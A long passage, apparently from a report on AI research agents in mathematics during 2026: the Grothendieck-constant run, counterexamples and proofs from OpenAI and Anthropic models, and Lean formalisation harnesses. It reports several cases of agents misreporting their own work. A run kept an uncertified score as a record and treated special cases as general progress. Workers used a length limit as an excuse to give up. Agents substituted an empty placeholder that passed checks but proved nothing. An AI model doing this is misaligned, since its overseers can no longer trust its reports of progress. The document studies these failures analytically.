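Session 56 therefore looked for an affine constraint on b₁ and b₃. Any valid constraint must allow the flat cut, with b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6. The system chose constraints that the flat cut only just satisfies:

b₃ ≥ (1 + λ)b₁ − (λ + 5/6), for λ ≥ 1/2.

Setting b₁ = 1 makes the right-hand side 1/6 whatever the value of λ, which controls only the slope. The right-hand side is zero when b₁ equals

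Γ = (λ + 5/6)/(1 + λ),

and this turns out to be the ceiling on γ.

To see why at λ = 1, where Γ = 11/12, write out the condition that limits γ. The first terms of the inverse of H give

γ/b₁ + |b₃|γ³/b₁⁴ + … ≤ 1.

If b₁ is at most 11/12, the first term alone keeps γ at or below 11/12. If b₁ is larger, the constraint forces b₃ to be positive, and the second term then pushes the sum above 1 when γ = 11/12. For the flat cut, the two terms are 0.917 and 0.128, which add up to 1.045. In both cases γ cannot exceed 11/12, and so

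K ≥ π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11.

At λ = 1 the constraint is b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6, so any scheme with b₃ = 0 must have b₁ ≤ 11/12, compared with b₁ = 1 for the flat cut. This trade-off applies to every scheme and is a precise form of the obstacle from sessions 12 to 17.

A smaller λ gives a better bound but a harder inequality to prove.

| λ | Ceiling Γ | Lower bound on K | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
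| about 1.63 | 0.93669 | 1.6770 | no better than Davie and Reeds |
| 1 | 11/12 | 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136 | proved and checked by the authors |
| 0.8 | 49/54 | 27π/49 ≈ 1.7311 | checked only by the system |
| 0.7 | 46/51 | 51π/92 ≈ 1.7415 | checked only by the system |
| 0.5 | 8/9 | 9π/16 ≈ 1.7671 | unproved |

Once it had the family, the system began to work towards the strongest member it could prove. The operators intervened for a third time because they first wanted to know whether the method gave any new lower bound. They told the system to pick a value of λ for which it could finish the proof, certify that case completely, and write it up before trying to improve the bound.

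### The proof at λ = 1

In session 57, the agent found that the case λ = 1 splits into manageable pieces. A scheme has one rule for the row arrows and another for the column arrows. The proof separates these rules into an agreement part and a disagreement part. The agreement part equals the common sign where the two rules give the same answer, and zero elsewhere. The disagreement part equals the first rule's sign where the two rules differ, and zero elsewhere.

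Agreement raises b₁ and b₃, while disagreement lowers them. To break the constraint, a scheme would need a large b₁ and a small b₃. Its agreement part would need a large linear component and a small cubic one, and its disagreement part would need a large cubic component.

The proof measures the straight-line component of the agreement part by a number x between 0 and 1. It must show that 2b₁ − b₃ is never more than 11/6, or about 1.833, and it does so in three ranges:

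- When x is between about 0.21 and 0.79, the agreement part contributes at most 2x² and the disagreement part at most 3(1 − x) − (1 − x)². These add up to x² − x + 2, which stays at or below 11/6 throughout the range. At x = 0.5, for example, it is 1.75.
- When x is larger, the agreement part cannot be so close to a straight line without also having a cubic component. That component raises b₃ by enough to keep the total within the limit. At x = 1 the bound is exactly 11/6, which is the value for the flat cut.
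- When x is smaller, a cruder estimate of 2x² + π/2 is enough.

The estimate for the disagreement part is the hardest step. Saha and colleagues first reduce it from any number of dimensions to functions on a line that take only the values −1, 0 and 1, then to a finite list of numerical inequalities. A computer checks the list with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits for every number instead of a rounded value. The inequality seems to hold with a comfortable margin, since it requires a certain ratio to be at least 1 and the smallest value found in numerical scans was about 1.43.

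### Who checked what

In sessions 58 to 64 the system checked its own proof for errors. It found one substantial gap, in the step from finite mixtures to more general ones, and repaired it. It also corrected an inequality it had applied in the wrong direction and filled a small gap in the range covered by the numerical check. The first complete write-up came about a day after session 56. The authors then revised the text and verified the proof themselves.

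Saha and colleagues state that they independently verified every theorem in their paper, including the lower bound of 6π/11 and the upper bound of 1.7819. The system also reached the two stronger lower bounds in the table within a week, by the same method, but these depend on the system's own checks. It also claimed an upper bound of 1.78133. In September, *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant* (Peng, 2026) described that value as "system-tested" because the authors had not yet independently checked its certificate.

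The review in sessions 58 to 64 shows that the system's checks have some value, but it had earlier accepted a record that it later had to withdraw.

### Two facts the summary lost

In session 4 the system wrote a fast program for estimating how good a scheme was. The program came with a warning that its scores were safe only for exploration. Later versions of the summary dropped the warning, but the system kept using the program. By session 44, one of the program's uncertified scores had become the project's record upper bound, 1.7802243.

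In session 8, the system had already proved a criterion for deciding whether a scheme is feasible, which would have ruled this record out. But the criterion disappeared from the summary in a handoff between sessions, even earlier than the warning did. The system withdrew the record 25 days later, after a test that proved the criterion again from scratch.

The archive contained both the warning and the criterion throughout, but the sessions made their decisions from the summary, which did not refer them to the originals. Danus's rule that only a verified fact can make a result count as proved might have prevented the mistake, since the session 44 score had no proof. A store with typed records, like RMA's, might also have helped by keeping the warning attached to the program.

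The system made a different kind of error with the restricted results of sessions 32 to 51. It kept them but gave them the wrong status, so searching the archive for missing facts would not have revealed the error. In session 55, the system found it only by checking how each result contributed to the general claim.

### Later progress on the constant

Other researchers soon improved on both the upper and lower bounds from the run. In September, Peng proved that K is at most 1.7813, just below the system's unchecked value, and credited GPT-6 Astra with both the construction and the verification software. Song and Yue then lowered the bound to 1.7805, and Ren reported 1.77975 with a rule that uses five random variables. In October, Peng's *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (2026) gave a complete computer-checked proof for Ren's rule, with a slightly weaker bound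 of 1.77987.

The largest advance since the run came the same month, when Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that K lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. They also estimated its value as about 1.779. Their method searches for both bounds at once. It keeps a pool of rounding rules and a candidate for the hardest possible problem, then alternates between two steps:

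1. It looks for the rules that do best on the current hard problem and adds them to the pool.
2. It adjusts the problem to make it as hard as possible for every rule in the pool.

The hard problem gives an estimate of the lower bound, and a mixture of rules from the pool gives an estimate of the upper bound. One search with GPT-6 Astra took 190 minutes and ended with estimates of 1.7792 and 1.7798. This method routinely switches from improving schemes to studying what limits them, a step the operators had to order in session 18.

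Those 190 minutes are not directly comparable with the 39 days of the run. The October search used a newer model and a method that three specialists had designed, and it produced estimates instead of proofs. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no choice of signs does better on the hard problem, which can be extremely difficult even when every search finds the same answer. Heilman and colleagues could not certify the best problem they found, so they used a simpler one for the proof. This is why their proved lower bound, 1.773, is below the estimate of 1.779.

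Their paper also shows that the run's proof of 6π/11 amounts to certifying one particular hard problem built from two components, compared with eleven for the problem behind the October bound.

These later results show that the system was trying to prove a true statement. If K is at least 1.773, then γ cannot exceed about 0.886 for any scheme, so the two-dimensional ceiling of 0.8866 holds for all schemes. The system spent fourteen sessions trying to prove this with methods that could not do so. The constraints found in session 56 could not have proved it either, since even the best of them would give only a lower bound of 1.767 on K.

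The operators' decision to change direction in session 18 also looks sound. The change raised the lower bound by 0.037, while the upper bound of 1.7813 could have fallen by at most 0.008, since K is now known to be at least 1.773. The upper-bound search could still have made progress, and others later improved on its result with more elaborate schemes.

The system was right to withdraw its record bound of K ≤ 1.7802243, because the scheme it had found did not prove that bound. The bound is nevertheless true, since K is below 1.7799.

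### Execution, judgement and state

Li and colleagues judge the system's technical execution strong. Once someone had chosen the next step, the system usually found the mathematics to carry it out. Their main example is the lower bound, for which the system found the affine constraint, reduced the problem to one dimension and produced the numerical certificate with comparatively little help. Experts in the field considered some of its ideas new.

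They are much less impressed by its research judgement. Besides the seventh variation, they report that the system sometimes undervalued a theoretical result compared with numerical evidence, and preferred a sharper result about a special case to a general one. It could usually step back and rethink when told to, but it didn't notice when it needed to. They call its upkeep of the research state fragile because of the lost warning and the lost criterion. They attribute both weaknesses to the kinds of mathematics that models are trained on.

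Two of the three verdicts are fairly clear. Sessions 12 to 17 show a failure of judgement, because the system had recorded all six failures correctly and still started a seventh variation. The record in session 44 shows a failure of state. The fourteen sessions are harder to classify. A system that reads in its own notes that the work is advancing has some reason to continue, so bad notes may explain part of what looks like bad judgement.

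Session 56 also complicates the verdict on judgement, because the system made a choice there about what to prove. The operators had asked for theory, but the system itself decided to look for a constraint that survives averaging and to accept a weaker result in return. It may mainly have trouble recognising when a project needs such a choice. If so, a harness could partly make up for this by prompting the system at regular intervals to check whether recent failures have a common cause. The operators asked for little more than that in their first directive, although they also knew that it was the right moment to ask.

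Heilman described the same split between execution and judgement with an older model. ChatGPT 5.2 helped with some lemmas for the March lower bound, but it did not contribute to the strategy, and many of its strategic suggestions "were of negative value". This account comes from outside the team, but it is only a brief remark in an acknowledgement.

The run is a single case without a control. The people who assessed the system had also built and directed it. They kept changing how it stored information while it worked, so the two lost facts do not show how often a fixed design would lose something important. Nobody repeated the run without the directives. Without them, the system might have tried an eighth variation, or it might have thought of the ceiling a few sessions later.

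## Old problems settled in hours or days, May to August 2026

The Grothendieck run took 39 days to narrow the range of one number. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had settled several famous problems, one in under an hour. If problems open for decades can be settled this quickly, research may not need long projects or the notes and summaries they rely on.

### Unit distances

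In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. When neighbouring points are 1 apart, a point in the middle of the grid has only 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all of those into unit distances. In larger grids, some distances occur in even more ways, so the number of unit distances grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive ε, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

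OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for a fixed positive δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose and had no harness for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI gave it the problem while testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

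Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain why people had missed this. Sawin points out that enlarging the set of points within any one fixed system gives Erdős's count again. The improvement appears only when the system becomes more complex (its "degree" grows) while the primes used in the construction stay fixed. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found that "a very scary dynamic".

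The model produced the proof in one response, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and found a shorter version.

### Cycle double covers

The six faces of a cube give six loops of four edges, and every edge lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians call this kind of collection a cycle double cover. In the 1970s, several of them conjectured that every graph has a cycle double cover unless it contains a bridge, an edge that no loop can pass through because removing it separates part of the graph from the rest.

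OpenAI published a proof in July by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model took just under an hour and used 64 subagents in parallel. OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* gives the full instructions:

- The model should assume that a proof exists, and should not search the web to find out whether the problem is open.
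- Subagents should start from very different approaches, and most should not know which approach is currently the favourite.
- The main agent should keep a register of approaches, grouped by their mathematical idea. If an approach stalls at a lemma as hard as the conjecture, the agent should mark it as blocked and reopen it only for a new idea.
- Proofs of special cases do not count as progress.
- Other subagents should check every candidate proof for particular mistakes, such as a "loop" that uses an edge twice.
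- The model should work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

The prompt lists general types of approach but doesn't indicate which one will work. Its rules on blocked approaches and special cases address two mistakes from the Grothendieck run, where the system began a seventh variation after six had failed and recorded proofs of special cases as general progress. People had to correct that system while it was running, but here they supplied some of the research judgement beforehand in the prompt.

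The proof is short and mostly combines methods people had already tried, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in enough effort.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together always go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, any two points go to different places, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

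On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its three coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (0, 0, −1/4) this is immediate. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so

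f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), works the same way. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is routine. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result a day later with a different proof checker. The conjecture remains open for maps in two variables.

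Much less is known about how Claude found the map. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell where the example came from. In September he showed how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026).

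### Ten results in one announcement

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Astra constructed a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it well. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture and found new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

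OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. This could be the total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 for each.

The companies disclosed very different amounts about how they obtained these results:

| Result | Prompt | Running time | Attempts | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | undisclosed | undisclosed | one response, but the number of other problems tried is undisclosed | checked and shortened the proof |
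| Cycle double cover | published in full | just under an hour | undisclosed | wrote detailed instructions |
| Jacobian conjecture | included encouragement, otherwise undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | suggested the problem |
| Ten advances | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | prepared the manuscripts with the model |

### A request to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic disclosed far more about a run on the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least 5/12 of them (41.6 per cent) do.

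Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In a first session in late July, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. According to Claude's account in the resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026), 106 of the ideas survived review as consistent fragments, but none amounted to even a partial proof.

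In early August Sumner told Claude to resume in a second session and urged it to take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities. Claude read the list of 106 ideas and found that each one restated a known theorem, was equivalent to the hypothesis, checked only finitely many cases, or was close to a tautology. It replied that this was not a problem it could "fix by believing harder", but agreed to keep trying and to report honestly whatever survived review.

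Claude then coordinated about 60 subagents, which did almost all the mathematics. Each received a written brief, a list of earlier reports to read, and instructions to test its idea on a control, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for the control must contain a mistake.

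The first two waves of subagents found only obstacles. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, shows how the goal then changed:

1. Sumner asked what steps might lead towards a proof. Claude listed six, in order of ambition, and Sumner told it to try them all at once.
2. A subagent called R4 tried to build a mathematical object that would make the hypothesis automatically true. It failed because a quantity that had to be positive was sometimes negative. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for twelve hours.
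3. About 21 hours into the session, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator returned to R4's obstacle and wondered whether counting the negative directions could limit the number of zeros off the line. The new aim was to show that such zeros are few, not that there are none.
4. A subagent called E2 took on this task and found that the count is always zero in the cases it could calculate, so it reveals nothing. E2 then counted the positive directions instead, and concluded that at least half of the zeros are on the line.

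Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows that E2 worked for three and a half hours and reached its main argument after a little over two.

### From one half to two thirds

E2's argument uses a large matrix, a square table of numbers that can be worked out either from the zeros or from the primes. Its eigenvalues measure how the matrix stretches space in different directions. For a range containing N zeros, the primes show that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality, the number of positive eigenvalues must then be at least

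N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4.

Each zero on the line can account for one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can account for only one. If a fraction q of the zeros is off the line, then

(1 − q) + q/2 ≥ 3/4,

so q is at most 1/2.

Sumner asked for two thirds, and the coordinator gave the problem to a new subagent. E2 had counted the off-line pairs but ignored how large their eigenvalues must be. In the extreme case, each zero on the line gives an eigenvalue of 1 and each off-line pair gives an eigenvalue of 2, with squares of 1 and 4. With a zeros on the line and p pairs off it,

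a + 2p = N and a + 4p = 4N/3,

which gives p = N/6 and a = 2N/3. The subagent proved an inequality showing that no other arrangement allows fewer zeros on the line. A better choice of test functions raised the result to 67.2 per cent.

An error cut this subagent off while it was writing, but its proof of the inequality was already on disk. The coordinator checked the proof and restarted the subagent, which applied it to the zeros in eleven minutes.

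The coordinator doubted E2's claim at first, because the result would beat a record that had taken people decades to reach. It sent the argument to three reviewers who couldn't see one another's work, and told each to look for a different kind of error. Another subagent re-proved the calculation with primes, given only its statement. About 38 hours after the session began, Claude concluded that a person should read the argument next. Alpöge and Ralph Furman then checked the proof, two outside experts read the paper, and another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version.

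### What the encouragement did

Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and suggests that they helped Claude overcome its scepticism. Claude is more guarded in its own account, saying that encouragement justified a broader search but could not replace checking.

Judging from the logs, Sumner's requests for more work seem to have mattered more than the praise. R4 started because Sumner wanted all six steps tried, E2 because he wanted new directions, and the two-thirds subagent because he wanted a better result. None of these requests contained the mathematics of the proof, and the three approaches based on Sumner's own suggestions all failed. Sumner kept the search going when results were discouraging, and Claude chose where to look. The operators in the Grothendieck run gave more direction, telling the system to turn its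 failures into a theorem. In Sumner's run, the coordinator reused R4's failure without being told to, although only after Sumner had asked for ideas.

Nobody repeated the run with neutral messages, so it is impossible to tell whether "believe in yourself" had any effect that "continue" would not have had.

### Why the answers could come quickly

A proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have had to cover infinitely many polynomial maps, but a single counterexample was enough to disprove it. That counterexample consists of three formulas that anyone can check. Because the check is quick and exact, a model can also make many wrong guesses without wasting anyone's time. The unit-distance counterexample is an infinite family, so it needs a proof, but Alon and colleagues give a complete one in a few pages.

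Other answers were hard to find mainly because they combined ideas that few people would have put together. According to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician could find the unit-distance construction only by spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expecting other number systems to help, and knowing the relevant number theory. If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each of these four conditions, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. A model that has broad knowledge and can work on a problem for a long time can meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts would also have found the counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Tsimerman warns that proofs always look more obvious once they are finished.

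W. T. Gowers suggests comparing the difficulty of such problems by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the unit-distance problem, one hint is "look for a counterexample", which had never occurred to him. If the hints amount to ten yes-or-no choices, there are about a thousand combinations, and a model might try them all. Forty choices give about a trillion combinations, but if a researcher can confirm each group of ten before going on, they take only four searches of about a thousand each. A long project can make progress this way, provided its confirmed results are recorded accurately.

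Some of the summer's results are general theorems rather than counterexamples. They include the cycle double cover proof, which applies to every bridgeless graph, and several of OpenAI's ten advances. In Howlett's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the number theorist James Maynard says the zeta result needed a new idea.

### Whether short runs can replace long projects

These results show that a problem can stay open for decades without needing a long project. Whether long projects are generally unnecessary also depends on how often short runs fail. OpenAI called its ten advances a selection and did not say how many problems it had tried. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company "did try other major problems without success". If each attempt cost $2,000 and one in fifty succeeded, the average cost per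 solution would be $100,000, including failed attempts. For First Proof, by contrast, OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, and it considers at least five likely to be correct.

The short runs also finished work that people had begun long before. The figure of 4N/3 in the zeta argument goes back to a calculation that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. His conclusions from it assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and several mathematicians have since removed parts of that assumption. In 2000 Enrico Bombieri connected negative eigenvalues with zeros off the critical line. In 2025 and 2026 Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow from removing it. E2 did not search the literature during its run, but a literature subagent later traced these connections. Similarly, the 14,831-line Lean version of the unit-distance proof in *Beyond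 the Library* (2026) assumes two earlier theorems.

The results are no less impressive for building on earlier work, since human mathematicians such as Wiles have done the same. But the times of an hour or a day and a half cover only the last stage of a much longer effort, and poor citation can hide the earlier stages. Wood found that OpenAI's unit-distance paper didn't properly credit closely related ideas, and Bloom criticised the missing citations in the cycle double cover proof.

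The choice of problems also favours short runs. Daniel Litt observes that companies go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Listed problems already have precise statements, and some are easier than their reputations suggest. Sutherland suggests that experts spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard, so they can miss an accessible solution. Litt thinks such problems have been fairly rare among well-known ones, but he expects models to find quite a few more. In his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, famous questions more often need new theory than a clever argument.

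Even a successful short run can reach a limit quickly. Alpöge and Furman calculate that arguments of the same kind cannot prove that more than about 68.2 per cent of the zeros are on the line. In September, Lamzouri (2026) found a simpler proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, and by October *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had raised the proven share only to 67.35 per cent. Maynard saw no way to extend these methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Neither of Sumner's sessions proved the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, in a separate six-week project.

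## Formalisation runs and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Formalisation tests whether agents can sustain a long project, but it involves much less uncertainty than research. The theorem already has a proof, which gives the agents a rough route to follow. Many agents can work on separate lemmas at once, and Lean rejects any invalid step. A long formalisation run can therefore show whether agents can keep a large body of work consistent, without also requiring them to find a new idea.

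### How a wrong definition spreads

Lean can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. Suppose several agents formalise the chessboard theorem. Two different squares are adjacent if they are next to each other in the same row or the same column, but the agent in charge of definitions writes "and" instead of "or". No two different squares share both a row and a column, so under this definition there are no dominoes.

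| Statement | Depends on | With the wrong definition |
|---|---|---|
| A. Every domino covers one black and one white square | adjacency | true, because there are no dominoes |
| B. If dominoes can cover a board, it has as many black squares as white | A | true, but only of an empty board |
| C. Without two opposite corners, a chessboard has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other | colours only | true |
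| D. Dominoes cannot cover that board | B and C | true, for the wrong reason |
| E. Dominoes can cover a chessboard without one black and one white square | adjacency | false |

Lean would accept proofs of A to D. The mistake would surface only at E, where an agent might spend days looking for a proof that doesn't exist. If the project ended at D, the mistake might go unnoticed. Once someone corrects the definition, A needs a new proof, but the proof of D still works because it uses only the statements of B and C.

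The system in *LeanMarathon* (June 2026) made mistakes of this kind while formalising research papers. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so a claim that a sum stays below a bound was true in Lean even for sums that grow forever. In another case, a condition on a random process was so weak that a process that never moves satisfied it. The system's agents caught both errors. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of other machine-written formalisations in which only about 43 per cent of the proved statements matched what their sources meant.

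### LeanMarathon

LeanMarathon's developers describe three ways a single long-running agent fails. It loses coherence, because repairing one part of a proof can break a distant part. It is overconfident about its own work. Its mistakes also become irreversible, because later work builds on them. The developers expect every agent to make such mistakes, so they designed the harness to stop them from spreading.

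The project's whole memory is a single Lean file called the blueprint. It gives every lemma in Lean and in ordinary mathematical language, with "sorry" in place of each missing proof. Four kinds of agent work on it:

- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the first version, with statements but no proofs.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems in Lean with the wording that people supplied. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
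- Each Worker receives one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It checks that the statement makes sense, looks for an easy counterexample, and then tries to prove it. It can add helper lemmas but can't change the statement.
- The Refiner repairs faulty statements that other agents report. If a repair breaks a finished proof, the Refiner must delete the whole proof, and a Worker starts again.

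The harness blocks any edit outside an agent's assigned region. A conventional program checks every change before it enters the blueprint, so no agent judges its own work. The program also rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because agents that have drifted from their goal tend to leave such lemmas behind.

The system in the Grothendieck run mistook restricted cases for general progress. A blueprint also makes that mistake harder to make, because the general claim stays marked "sorry" no matter how many restricted cases the agents prove.

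The developers tested LeanMarathon on two recent papers about Erdős problems. One of the papers generalises Aletheia's result on problem 1051. In three runs, LeanMarathon proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The runs cost $257, $189 and $624 at list prices. The most expensive run took 40 rounds and 71 hours of agent time, and the Refiner reopened one lemma in ten rounds. Much of the work went into steps that the papers skip. One proof grew from about 62 lines of prose to roughly 84 lemmas and theorems, 22 of them to justify the words "an induction gives".

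One run also exposed a gap in a published proof. The paper applied a lower bound to every term in a range, but its assumptions allowed one of those terms to violate the bound. A Worker reported the step, and the Refiner changed an earlier lemma to repair the argument.

An earlier version of the harness had failed on the same paper. After about twelve days and eight restarts, its file was longer than the finished one but still had 26 gaps, and it had proved none of the four targets. The final version needed about three days. The developers had changed two things:

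- The old Refiner couldn't read the paper. When a lemma stalled, it invented machinery that the paper never used, and the blueprint drifted further away with each repair.
- The old Workers could give up on a lemma if they expected its proof to exceed a fixed length, and they used this as an excuse. Workers now have to name an actual defect.

The developers conclude that both changes were necessary, but they made both at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Agents cited the length limit in only 14 of the 137 problems they reported in the failed run, which suggests that the Refiner's lack of access to the paper contributed more to the failure.

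Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after running for more than 40 hours on one and more than 24 on the other. Its design isn't public, so its failure doesn't show how much LeanMarathon's rules contributed.

LeanMarathon failed on OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which needs number theory that Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, doesn't contain. Its agents replaced the missing number system with an empty placeholder. The result passed every check but proved nothing useful, and the run stalled when later steps needed the actual number system.

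### From Gauss to Fermat

Earlier in 2026, people still did much of the work in large formalisations. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's solution to the problem of packing equal spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. People began the work in March 2024 and continued it for almost two years before Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026.

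Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a project from the following month that produced 10,445 lines in ten days. It used 2.8 billion tokens, cost about $6,300 and needed 229 human prompts. The Fermat run in August took one day longer and produced about a thousand times as many lines, even excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with £1 million of funding over five years. For those five years, he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, April 2026) still presented automatic formalisation as something that might help later.

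### Eleven days in August

Anthropic announced on 4 September that Claude had formalised the entire proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The project came from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalisation. The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, the agents also duplicated work.

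The successful run used Prove2Me, the Columbia group's platform. Chen and colleagues explain that it keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof, so an agent can prove a theorem from other statements that nobody has proved yet. In the chessboard example, one agent could prove D from B and C on the first morning, leaving B and C to others. Once B and C were proved, the platform would mark D as proved too.

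Statements on Prove2Me can't change after publication, so nobody can alter a lemma while others are relying on it. Agents that fill gaps in shared files interfere with each other's work, and after each change Lean has to recompile everything that depends on the changed file. Prove2Me avoids most of these problems by checking each proof against only the statements it uses. It also describes every theorem in plain language, so agents can search for results to reuse. An agent in a new session can look up which statements are still open without relying on another agent's summary of the project.

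Dozens of Claude agents wrote statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline:

- By the end of day 2, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems.
- On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument from Barry Mazur's work, one of the proof's main parts. They finished it that evening.
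- On day 6, the total passed 10,000.
- On day 10, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that the plan had rated at "weeks", mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.
- At 10 pm on day 11, an agent proved the last open statement. Everything above it in the graph closed within seconds, including Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

Other estimates were too low. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another then noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the plan expected to take months. The agents were evidently much better at proving statements than at predicting how long the proofs would take. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself, so they may not be typical.

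False statements were a more serious source of delay. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste hours trying to prove it or building on it while it was still unproved. They therefore usually checked a statement before working on it. On day 9, they found and corrected a false statement, and they finished that branch of the proof less than three hours later.

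The agents also made mistakes when checking. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent rechecked an argument after another agent objected, and discovered that it had approved a false lemma. It had assumed that if two maps agree after multiplication by a number, they must be equal. The same assumption fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics. During the run they sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, as in Tianyi Peng's instruction "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The human decision to move to Prove2Me after the failed attempts seems to have mattered more. However, Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, and the run reused work from those attempts, which supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

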